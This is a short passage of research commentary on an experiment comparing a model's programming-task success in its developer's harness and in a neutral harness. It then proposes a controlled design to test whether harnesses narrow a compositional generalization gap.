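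Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 80 programming tasks in its developer's harness and in a neutral one. The success rates were 48.8% and 50.0%, too close to establish a difference. But in the developer's harness, the model scored 9 points lower on tasks from software repositories and almost 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

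Neither experiment withheld particular combinations, so they do not directly test Zhang and Khattab's claim. A direct test could use a controlled prompt that shows some combinations and withholds others, and compare performance on both sets with and without the harness. If the harness improved both equally, it would have made the task easier in general. If it mainly improved the withheld combinations, it would have reduced the generalization gap, and the experimenter could then examine the individual calls to see whether the model or the software had combined the parts.
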